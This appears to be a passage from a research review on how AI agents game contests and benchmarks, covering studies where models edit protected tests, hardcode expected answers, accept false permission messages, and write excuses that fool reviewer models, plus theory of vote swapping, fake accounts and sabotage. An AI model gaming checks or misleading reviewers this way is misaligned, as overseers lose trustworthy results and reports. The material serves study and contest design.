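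"Cheating" is a harsh word for what the models did under the loosest instructions, because no program could both follow the description and pass all the tests. But removing the instruction to pass the tests made little difference, which suggests that the models treated passing visible tests as the real goal even when they were no longer told to. In a contest, an agent might similarly give more weight to a published scoring script than to the rules.

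Wording alone had much less effect on 349 larger tasks, which involve repairing real software. The table compares it with two other remedies on these tasks.

| Change | GPT-5 cheats | Claude Opus 4.1 cheats | Success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser instructions | 66% | 55% | Not reported |
| Strict instructions | 54% | 50% | Baseline |
| Strict instructions and a command to give up | 9% | Little change | Slightly lower |
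| Hidden tests | Near 0% | Near 0% | Lower |

### Permission to give up

An instruction to stop seems to work much better when the software lets the agent stop. The strict instructions already told agents to stop if a test was flawed, but the software normally made them use a fixed number of turns and sent back the failed tests after each submission. The new command ended the run at once. It had a large effect on GPT-5 and also reduced o3's cheating rate from 49% to 12%.

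Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that giving models a way out greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models but left gaming by the others unchanged or slightly higher. In the file task, where an agent could skip the empty file and still complete the rest, gaming fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. The option worked less well in the coding settings, where giving up meant submitting nothing. The same problem may arise in contests, because an agent that withdraws loses its chance of a prize.

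#### Stopping without reporting the problem

An organiser also needs to know when a test is faulty. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) used seven of the impossible repair tasks to see whether newer agents (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) would report the conflict, stop or change the protected test. All three could choose from the same list of actions, which included asking a human for help.

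The wording strongly affected whether Fable reported the conflict. When the instructions put the tests off limits but didn't say what to do about a flawed one, Fable asked for human help in all 53 runs. When they told it to stop if it found a flawed test, it asked for help in only 6 of 28. It never changed the test under either wording. A bare instruction to stop can therefore prevent cheating but leave the organiser without an explanation. The response also varied by model. Under the first wording, Sol asked for help in only 10 of 53 runs.

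Agents changed the protected test in 3 of 202 valid runs, all among the 52 runs in which a message falsely claimed that a person had given permission. In a contest where agents read each other's posts, a rival could send such a message.

The low total doesn't show that newer models have stopped cheating on impossible tasks. Zhang told the agents at the start that the tests contradicted each other, so they didn't have to discover it. The count also covers only changes to the protected test, so it would miss the expected answers that Sol wrote into its code in the experiment with a scripted teammate. Zhong and colleagues counted any program that passed.

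### Removing the opportunity

Thaman changed the environment instead of the wording. In the ordinary version of *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, agents could read files that revealed parts of the answer, and the grader accepted some results without checking the work. The hardened version restricted file access, protected the grader, checked intermediate steps and required a stricter output format.

With hardening, exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, a relative fall of 87.7%, or 57 fewer exploits per 1,000 runs. The absolute benefit depends on how often a model cheats without hardening. If the same relative fall applied to every model, hardening would prevent about 122 exploits per 1,000 runs by DeepSeek-R1-Zero but only about 8 by GPT-4o, whose original rate was 0.9%.

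The average success rate was 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The stricter output format therefore didn't cause a noticeable number of extra failures. Protecting the grader reduced exploits by 41.5%, the most of any single measure, and restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%. These figures come from automatic rules that recognise known kinds of exploit, which could have missed new kinds.

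A low exploit rate on easy tasks is also weak evidence that the rate will be low on harder ones. When Thaman made the honest work longer without changing the shortcuts, all 13 models cheated more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite on their impossible tasks, where agents cheated more if the original task was easy. The two results are compatible because extra honest work makes an existing shortcut more attractive, but finding a shortcut on an impossible task in complicated software takes effort.

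#### Checks that leave the opportunity open

Hiding the tests stopped nearly all the cheating in *ImpossibleBench*, but it also removed information that agents used for honest work. Zhong and colleagues also let agents read the tests but not edit them. This restored honest performance and worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, but agents could still write code that treated the tested cases differently from all others.

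An organiser can instead leave the opportunity open and look for cheating afterwards, as KernelGuard does in programming contests. Zhong and colleagues tested two Claude models as reviewers. The models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short tasks but only 42% to 65% on large ones. Some agents had described the code that passed a faulty test as necessary for compatibility with older software, and the reviewer accepted this explanation. A contest that relies on such a reviewer may favour agents that write convincing excuses.

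### How well agents follow ordinary rules

Many of the failures in Circle's hackathon, such as missing headers, brought the agents no benefit. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such failures are by giving 12 models 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. The rules, spread across places such as project files and skill descriptions, covered output format, order of work, numerical limits and tool use. The tasks weren't built around a loophole, so most failures probably came from inability or inattention.

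The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied. These figures overstate how well they follow instructions, because an agent would sometimes do what a rule requires without being told. The models followed between 66.1% and 78.6% of the rules that went against their usual habits. A language model gave most of the verdicts, and the researchers chose tasks partly for how well they separated the models, so the figures do not predict how often agents would follow rules in an ordinary contest.

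#### Meeting every rule at once

A contest may reject an entry for a single error. If an agent follows each of five rules 85.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it follows all five 47% of the time (0.859⁵). At 72.1% per rule, that falls to 19%.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 text and format rules at once and used a program to check every answer. With eight rules, models met an average of 41% of them but met all eight in only 5.7% of answers. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 did so at three or fewer. Having a model correct its own answer, or giving it five attempts, delayed this drop by only one or two rules.

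Vasileva argues that the chance of meeting all the rules is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each one. This can't be true of the averages, because 0.41 to the eighth power is less than 0.1%, far below the observed 5.7%. Much of the success comes from strong models and easy rules, which can't be seen in an average. The 47% and 19% above may be too low for the same reason, although the chance of meeting every rule clearly falls much faster than the chance of meeting any single rule.

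Many of these rules, such as avoiding a certain letter throughout an essay, are stranger than a contest header. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread one to three format rules over conversations of four to ten turns, keeping only tasks that a strong model had already solved. The best model met every rule in 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The number of rules mattered far more than the length of the conversation, which had no detectable effect. Agents also broke early rules no more often than recent ones, so memory isn't the main difficulty.

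#### Placement, repetition and reminders

Moving a rule to a different part of a document can increase compliance, even if the wording stays the same. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) found that doing this in one experiment on software specifications raised compliance from 23% to 42%. Stating the rule in both places worked less well than stating it only in the better one. The move affected only one of the two models, so there is no general best position. Circle stated its five-vote rule twice, in different words, but an organiser can't assume that repeating a rule strengthens it.

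The length of the file seems to matter less. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found no detectable difference in compliance between instruction files of 25 and 500 lines. Compliance tended to fall as an agent wrote more code in a session, which is a reason to repeat a rule when the agent needs it. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with long conversations in which repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22 percentage points.

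A contest's rules may also conflict with other instructions. In a small test by Huang and colleagues, agents tended to follow system prompts, project files and the user's request over tool and skill descriptions. An agent may therefore follow its owner if the owner's request conflicts with a contest's skill file. However, the test covered only four conflicts in coding tasks, and an agent might treat the full text of a skill file differently from its description.

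*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 written instructions in real software projects with what coding agents did and found an average compliance of 59.8%. The average is misleading because agents followed many of the instructions every time and many others never. Random slips would not produce that split, so a trial run with a few agents could reveal many of the rules that agents will ignore.

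### What each remedy costs

Better wording had little measurable downside in these experiments, but adding rules can lower compliance. In Vasileva's test, each extra rule reduced the average chance of meeting any single rule by about 8%. Prohibitions may have a smaller effect. Huang and colleagues found that failures were concentrated in rules that require an action, and Kutomanov cites a study in which a second task made models miss format requirements but hardly affected their compliance with prohibitions. Forbidding self-votes would probably burden honest agents less than requiring another header.

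Giving agents the option to quit has a small drawback in tests, where some quit tasks they could have solved. In a contest, quitting harms the entrant much more if it means losing the prize. Letting entrants report a faulty rule and stay in the contest would avoid this, but none of these studies tested that option with a prize at stake.

Enforcing a rule can remove an exploit that clearer wording only discourages, and Thaman's results suggest that enforcement need not hurt honest agents. The organiser has to do more work, however, to find the weak points and keep checking for new ones. For format rules, the choice of checker also matters. Kutomanov describes an experiment with ten simultaneous rules in which a language model judged 65.7% of answers fully compliant, while a program accepted only 21.3%. Xu and colleagues recommend using programs for such rules because they give the same result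 every time. A program can also check entries before the deadline, as Colosseum's entry software did.

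## Theory: why incentive rules invite gaming

Some contest rules reward gaming no matter who enters. Economists and computer scientists have proved several results of this kind, mostly before language models existed. These results concern what a contestant stands to gain, so they apply equally to a person, a simple program or a language model, provided the contestant acts to win the prize and can find a way to do so.

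### When contestants elect the winner

Suppose agents A, B, C and D compete for one prize, and each votes for one of the others. The agent with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties. A and B have the best projects. In an honest vote, A and D vote for B, while B and C vote for A.

| Votes cast | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | A and B tie |
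| A votes for D instead | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A wins |
| A votes for D and B votes for C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | All four tie |
| C and D vote for each other, A and B are honest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | All four tie |

A gains by voting for the weak project D, whatever B does. Switching to D raises A's chance of winning from a half to certainty if B is honest, and from zero to a quarter if B has switched to C. B has the same incentive to switch, but if both do, each wins a quarter of the time instead of half. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The organiser loses too, because they can no longer tell from the votes which projects are good.

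In the last row, C and D exchange votes. They had no chance in the honest vote, but now they each get a quarter. All of their gain comes from A and B, who did nothing wrong.

Circle's hackathon left more room for vote exchanges than this example, because its skill file required at least five votes and set no maximum. Each extra swap gives both partners one more vote for writing one more comment, so an agent with thirty partners collects thirty votes. Six agents could also vote only for each other, and each would meet the five-vote requirement and receive five votes without opening any project outside the group.

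### Impartial mechanisms

An organiser can remove the reason to vote against strong rivals by making sure that no contestant's vote affects that contestant's own chances. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, call such a rule impartial. If xᵢ is agent i's vote, x₋ᵢ is everyone else's votes and φ is the rule that picks the winner, then for any two votes xᵢ and xᵢ′ that i could cast:

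φ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = i if and only if φ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) = i

In words, if agent i wins, it would still have won if it had voted differently. Giving the prize to whoever has the most votes fails this test, and no tie-breaking rule can fix that. In the four-way tie above, some agent must win. If the tie-break picks A, then A could have lost by voting for B instead, because B would have had two votes.

*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies a version closer to Circle's contest, in which agents may vote for as many others as they like. Its rule can also use chance, so an agent's votes must never change its *probability* of winning. To ensure this, the rule divides the agents into groups at random and ignores all votes within a group. With two groups and one prize, a coin toss decides which group the winner comes from, and only the other group's votes count.

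#### Six agents in two groups

Suppose six agents cast one vote each.

| Agent | Votes for | Votes received |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 2 |
| B | E | 3 |
| C | B | 0 |
| D | B | 0 |
| E | A | 1 |
| F | A | 0 |

If the draw puts A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in the other, the votes that A and C cast for B don't count. If the coin picks the first group, A wins with two votes, from E and F, while B gets one. If it picks the second, E wins with B's vote. B can't improve its own chances by voting differently, because B's vote counts only when B is not a candidate.

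The drawback is that B, the most popular agent, can't win under this split. With two groups of three, there are 20 equally likely combinations of split and coin toss. Across all of them, B wins 40% of the time, A 30% and E 25%. In the remaining 5%, the winner is C, D or F, none of which received any votes. The winner averages 2.05 votes, compared with B's three.

#### The cost in the quality of the winner

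Alon and colleagues prove that the winner under the two-group rule has, on average, at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular agent. Their worst case is a contest with only one vote. The agent that received it can win only if the coin picks its group, which happens half the time, and its supporter is in the other group, which happens about half the time.

Alon and colleagues also prove that no impartial rule for a single prize can guarantee more than half. Fischer and Klimm, in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, later found a different random rule that reaches this limit. The loss shrinks when there are many equal prizes, but with a single prize, an organiser who wants impartial voting has to accept that a clearly less popular project will sometimes win.

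Holzman and Moulin show that when each agent nominates one other, no impartial rule that avoids chance can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that an agent nominated by everyone else wins. One of their simpler rules gives the prize to any agent with a majority of the counted votes, and otherwise to a default winner chosen in advance. The rule is impartial because an agent's own vote can affect how it compares with others, but not whether it reaches a fixed threshold. However, the default winner may have no nominations.

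The default is needed only because someone has to win. An organiser who could pay every project that reached, say, 20 votes would have an impartial rule without a default, but would not know the total cost in advance. Olckers and Walsh, who survey this research, also conclude that flexibility in the number of prizes is crucial.

Circle could also have made the voting impartial by letting agents enter only one of its three tracks and vote only in the other two, so that their votes could never affect their own chances. But then a project's closest competitors, who may understand it best, could not have voted on it.

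### Swapped votes and extra accounts

Under an impartial rule, an agent's vote can't affect its own result, so the agent has no reason to vote against a strong rival. But it has no reason to vote honestly either, and it can trade its vote away without hurting its own chances. Voting across tracks could make these trades easier, because an agent could trade with partners that aren't competing with it.

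In the six-agent example, if C and D vote for each other instead of B, each one's chance of winning rises from about 2% to about 13%, and B's falls from 40% to 20%. The random groups make the deal less valuable, since the votes count only if the two agents land in different groups, but both agents still benefit from it.

Alon and colleagues prove that this problem is close to unavoidable. They study rules under which no group of agents can all gain by misreporting their votes together. When n agents compete for one prize, no such rule can guarantee that the winner's average vote count will be more than 1/(n − 1) of the highest count. A lottery that ignores the votes guarantees 1/n, which is almost as good.

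The proof needs only two colluders:

1. When nobody votes, at least two agents each win with a probability of at most 1/(n − 1). Call them i and j.
2. Let i and j vote for each other. If both gained, the rule would reward collusion, so at least one of them, say i, still has a chance of at most 1/(n − 1).
3. Now i withdraws its vote. Its own chance can't change, because the rule is impartial. But i is now the only agent with any votes, and it still almost never wins.

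In a contest with 204 entrants, the best possible guarantee would be about 0.5% of the top vote count. This is a worst case with a single vote, and a rule could do much better on the votes that real contests produce. But it means an organiser can't expect a better counting rule to make vote exchanges pointless while still reliably picking popular projects.

An owner with many accounts can game the rule without a partner. If F's owner registers six more accounts that all vote for F, there are twelve agents in two groups of six, and on average just over three of the new accounts land in the group opposite F. No rival in the example has more than three votes in total. The impartial rule treats every account as a separate contestant, so it makes no allowance for accounts that all serve the same owner. The extra accounts play the same role as the helpers in Southampton's Prisoner's Dilemma team.

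#### Making fake accounts expensive

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Circle researchers, addresses this problem in markets where agents buy online services. It proposes rating a new service by following payments. The method starts with the services a buyer already pays, finds other accounts that pay them too, and looks at what else those accounts buy. A cheat can move money between its own accounts for little more than a transaction fee, but to connect those accounts to a service the buyer already uses, it has to pay that service real money.

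If the cheat spends m dollars on these outside services, its rating can't exceed m, however many accounts it creates. A hundred accounts that spend $1 each face the same limit as one that spends $100, although splitting the money can help the cheat reach it. The proof assumes that the cheat doesn't own any of the services the buyer already uses.

Ramji and colleagues tested this on the payment records of 813 buyers. Under a rating that only counted accounts, a cheat could have reached first place for every buyer by spending $358. Under the best of their three new ratings, the same result would have cost $8,259. The two ratings predicted which new service a buyer would choose next about equally well.

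The method would be harder to apply to a contest, because many entrants have no payment history and weighting votes by spending would favour rich owners. Making fake accounts more expensive also deters a cheat only if they cost more than the cheat expects to win. Two genuine agents with long payment histories could still swap votes, because the method doesn't affect deals between real accounts.

### Paying for votes and getting votes

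Circle intended the five-vote rule to get agents to discuss a wide range of projects, but an organiser can count votes much more easily than it can tell whether a voter has read anything. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in jobs where an employer can measure only some of the work. If the employer pays for the measured part, workers shift effort to it from the rest. For example, a teacher paid by test scores has a reason to drill pupils for the test and neglect everything else. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can be better than a bonus.

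In a contest with Circle's rule, let p be an agent's chance of winning after it has cast five votes, V the prize, t the time it spends on each project it votes for, and c the cost of that time. Its expected payoff is:

pV − 5ct

Since p doesn't depend on t, the agent's best choice is to spend no time. A bigger prize makes the agent more eager to cast the five votes, but no more careful about them. Careful reading may even hurt the agent, because an informed vote is more likely to help a strong rival.

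Careless votes can also outweigh careful ones. Suppose 20 agents volunteer to compare two projects, and each picks the better one 80% of the time. The better project then wins more than 99% of the time. If a participation rule adds 100 votes cast at random, the better project wins only about 87% of the time. If 20 of the 100 extra voters judge as accurately as the volunteers, the figure returns to about 99%. The rule therefore helps only if enough of the agents it forces to vote also read the projects, or if there would otherwise be too few volunteers.

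Requiring a written review with each vote adds little incentive to read the project, because a language model can produce a plausible review from the title. The organiser would have to check something that depends on having read the project, such as whether the voter noticed a fault the organiser already knew about.

### Sabotage between rivals

A contestant can win by doing better work or by making a rival's work worse. In 1989, the economist Edward Lazear studied this kind of sabotage among employees who compete for promotion. Because only relative performance matters, an employee gains as much from setting a rival back one step as from moving one step ahead. A larger prize therefore encourages both honest effort and sabotage.

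A simple version has two contestants, each of whom chooses an amount of effort e and sabotage s. Let W be the prize and g the increase in the chance of winning from a one-unit lead. Suppose effort costs ½e² and sabotage costs ½ks², so a higher k means that sabotage is harder. Each contestant then chooses:

e = gW and s = gW/k

If k is 2, each contestant does half as much sabotage as useful work, and doubling the prize doubles both. An organiser who also counts the contestants' costs should then offer only a third of the prize that would be best without sabotage. Lazear similarly concluded that pay should be more equal among people who can harm each other's work.

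This gives organisers a reason to avoid large winner-takes-all prizes where agents can interfere with each other. The reason is weaker in a large field, because an agent that harms one rival out of 200 helps the other 199 about as much as it helps itself. Sabotage is more attractive when one act affects the whole field, as when Deep Maize blocked the suppliers in the supply-chain game.

The agents that Deep Maize blocked seem to have benefited, which also shows a limit of the model, since it treats sabotage as harmful to the rival and a loss to the organiser. Agents in Circle's contest had less room for direct sabotage because they could add votes to a project but not remove them. They could still advertise under a rival's entry or vote for its weaker competitors.

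### Rules that can't cover every case

Organisers can't write rules complete enough to prevent all gaming, for reasons Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield explain in a 2018 paper on incomplete contracts and AI alignment. They compare a reward for an AI system with a contract between people. Contracts leave gaps, even when competent people write them, because the parties can't foresee every situation, describing each one would cost too much, and a court couldn't verify some of the terms.

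Human contracts usually work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase without being told to, and a court would hold the worker responsible for kicking it over. A machine that only maximises a reward for moving boxes isn't guided by law or custom, so it may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need some equivalent of these shared norms, because designers can't write all of them into the reward.

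The NVFP4 kernel contest had this sort of gap because its official rules did not explicitly require each timed call to do its own work. NVIDIA had the right to disqualify unfair entries, which is a common way to handle such gaps because it lets someone decide unforeseen cases later.

Language models have changed part of this argument. Today's agents were trained on a lot of text about laws and customs, and they can often say what a rule was for. METR's questions to o3 suggested that an agent sometimes knows the unwritten rule and breaks it anyway.

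### When a score can't be gamed

A contest score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the organiser really wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy is guaranteed to be safe. They call an agent's complete way of acting a policy, written π. J₁(π) is how well the policy does on the true goal, on average, and J₂(π) is how well it does on the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that:

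J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

π scores higher on the proxy, although π′ is better. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, so a higher proxy score can never mean a worse result.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally important. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all, because ignoring the kitchen can make two unequal outcomes score the same but never makes the worse one score higher.

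This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. It cleans 1.5 rooms on average but scores only 0.5 on the proxy. A robot that always cleans only the attic cleans one room but scores 1.

The main theorem shows that this happens in general. If the set of policies includes all random ones, and neither measure gives every policy the same value, then the pair is unhackable only if, for all π and π′:

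J₁(π) < J₁(π′) if and only if J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

A proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does. Skalse and colleagues give a short argument for agents that can choose a whole plan at random when they start. If the proxy and the true goal never rank two policies in opposite orders, some policy is best on both measures and another is worst on both. An agent can choose between these two with a weighted coin, and by changing the weight it can match any other policy's value on either measure. If a policy matched one weight on the true goal and a different weight on the proxy, a coin with a weight in between would score higher than that policy on one measure and lower on the other. This would contradict the assumption, so the two weights must always be equal, and the two measures must rank all policies the same way. A longer proof covers agents that make a new random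 choice at every step.

The result means that an organiser's score will rank some pair of entries wrongly if it is simpler than the real goal and contestants are free enough in what they do. But if contestants can choose from only a finite set of policies, a useful proxy that can't be gamed always exists, although the organiser may not want it or be able to find it. This gives some theoretical support for limiting what agents can submit, as Colosseum did with its list of tags. Such limits don't help much in a contest to write software, where an entry can be almost any program.

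#### How much the theorem proves

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A single brilliant project that scores badly makes a score hackable, even if no agent would ever build it. They also stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". An agent still has to find a policy that exploits the gap, and the theorem doesn't cover how hard that is.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less demanding definition. It compares a policy optimised for a proxy with a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving under which the proxy tracks the true goal reasonably well. Reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy does worse on the true goal than the base policy, or J₁(π) < J₁(π_base). In a contest, the base policy could be what entrants would do without the incentive rule. By this definition, the participation rule that lowered the better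 project's chance from 99% to 87% led to reward hacking, because the organiser would have been better off without it. A rule that improves the overall result does not count as a failure, even if some agents exploit it. This definition is closer to what an organiser needs to know, but applying it requires a guess about how agents would have behaved without the rule.

### Failures that incentives don't explain

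All the results about voting, effort and sabotage assume that contestants pursue the prize competently, but many entrants in Circle's hackathon did not. The model of the five-vote rule predicts that entrants will vote carelessly, yet some of the best projects missed out on a prize because their entrants hadn't cast the required votes. The effort of voting can't account for this, since five votes took only five short comments. The $30,000 prize pool comes to about $147 for each of the 204 submissions, and a strong project could expect far more.

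The theory fits the vote exchanges, the advertising and any self-votes that counted, since each could help the agent responsible. It also fits the kernel entries that exploited the timer and the rush to buy parts in the supply-chain game. It doesn't explain missing headers, invented tracks, repeated votes for the same project or the unreadable moves in MindGames. Increasing the prize would probably do little to reduce these, because the agents already had a reason to avoid them.

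Some agents also pass up gains that, in theory, they should take. GPT-5.5 refused to fix prices in Vending-Bench Arena, and several Claude models never cheated on impossible programming tasks. Circle suggests that future organisers explicitly tell agents not to collude. In these economic models, a ban without a penalty has no effect because it doesn't change the gains from collusion. In experiments, however, forbidding an exploit often reduced it a lot, so many agents evidently take rules into account even when they would gain by breaking them.

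The prize may also matter more to the owner than to the agent. An agent told only to enter a hackathon may treat the task as finished once it has posted a project, although its owner would have liked it to return and vote. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis would then apply to the owner, who decides what to ask for, and the votes would be missing because the owner's instructions, which the organiser never sees, were incomplete.
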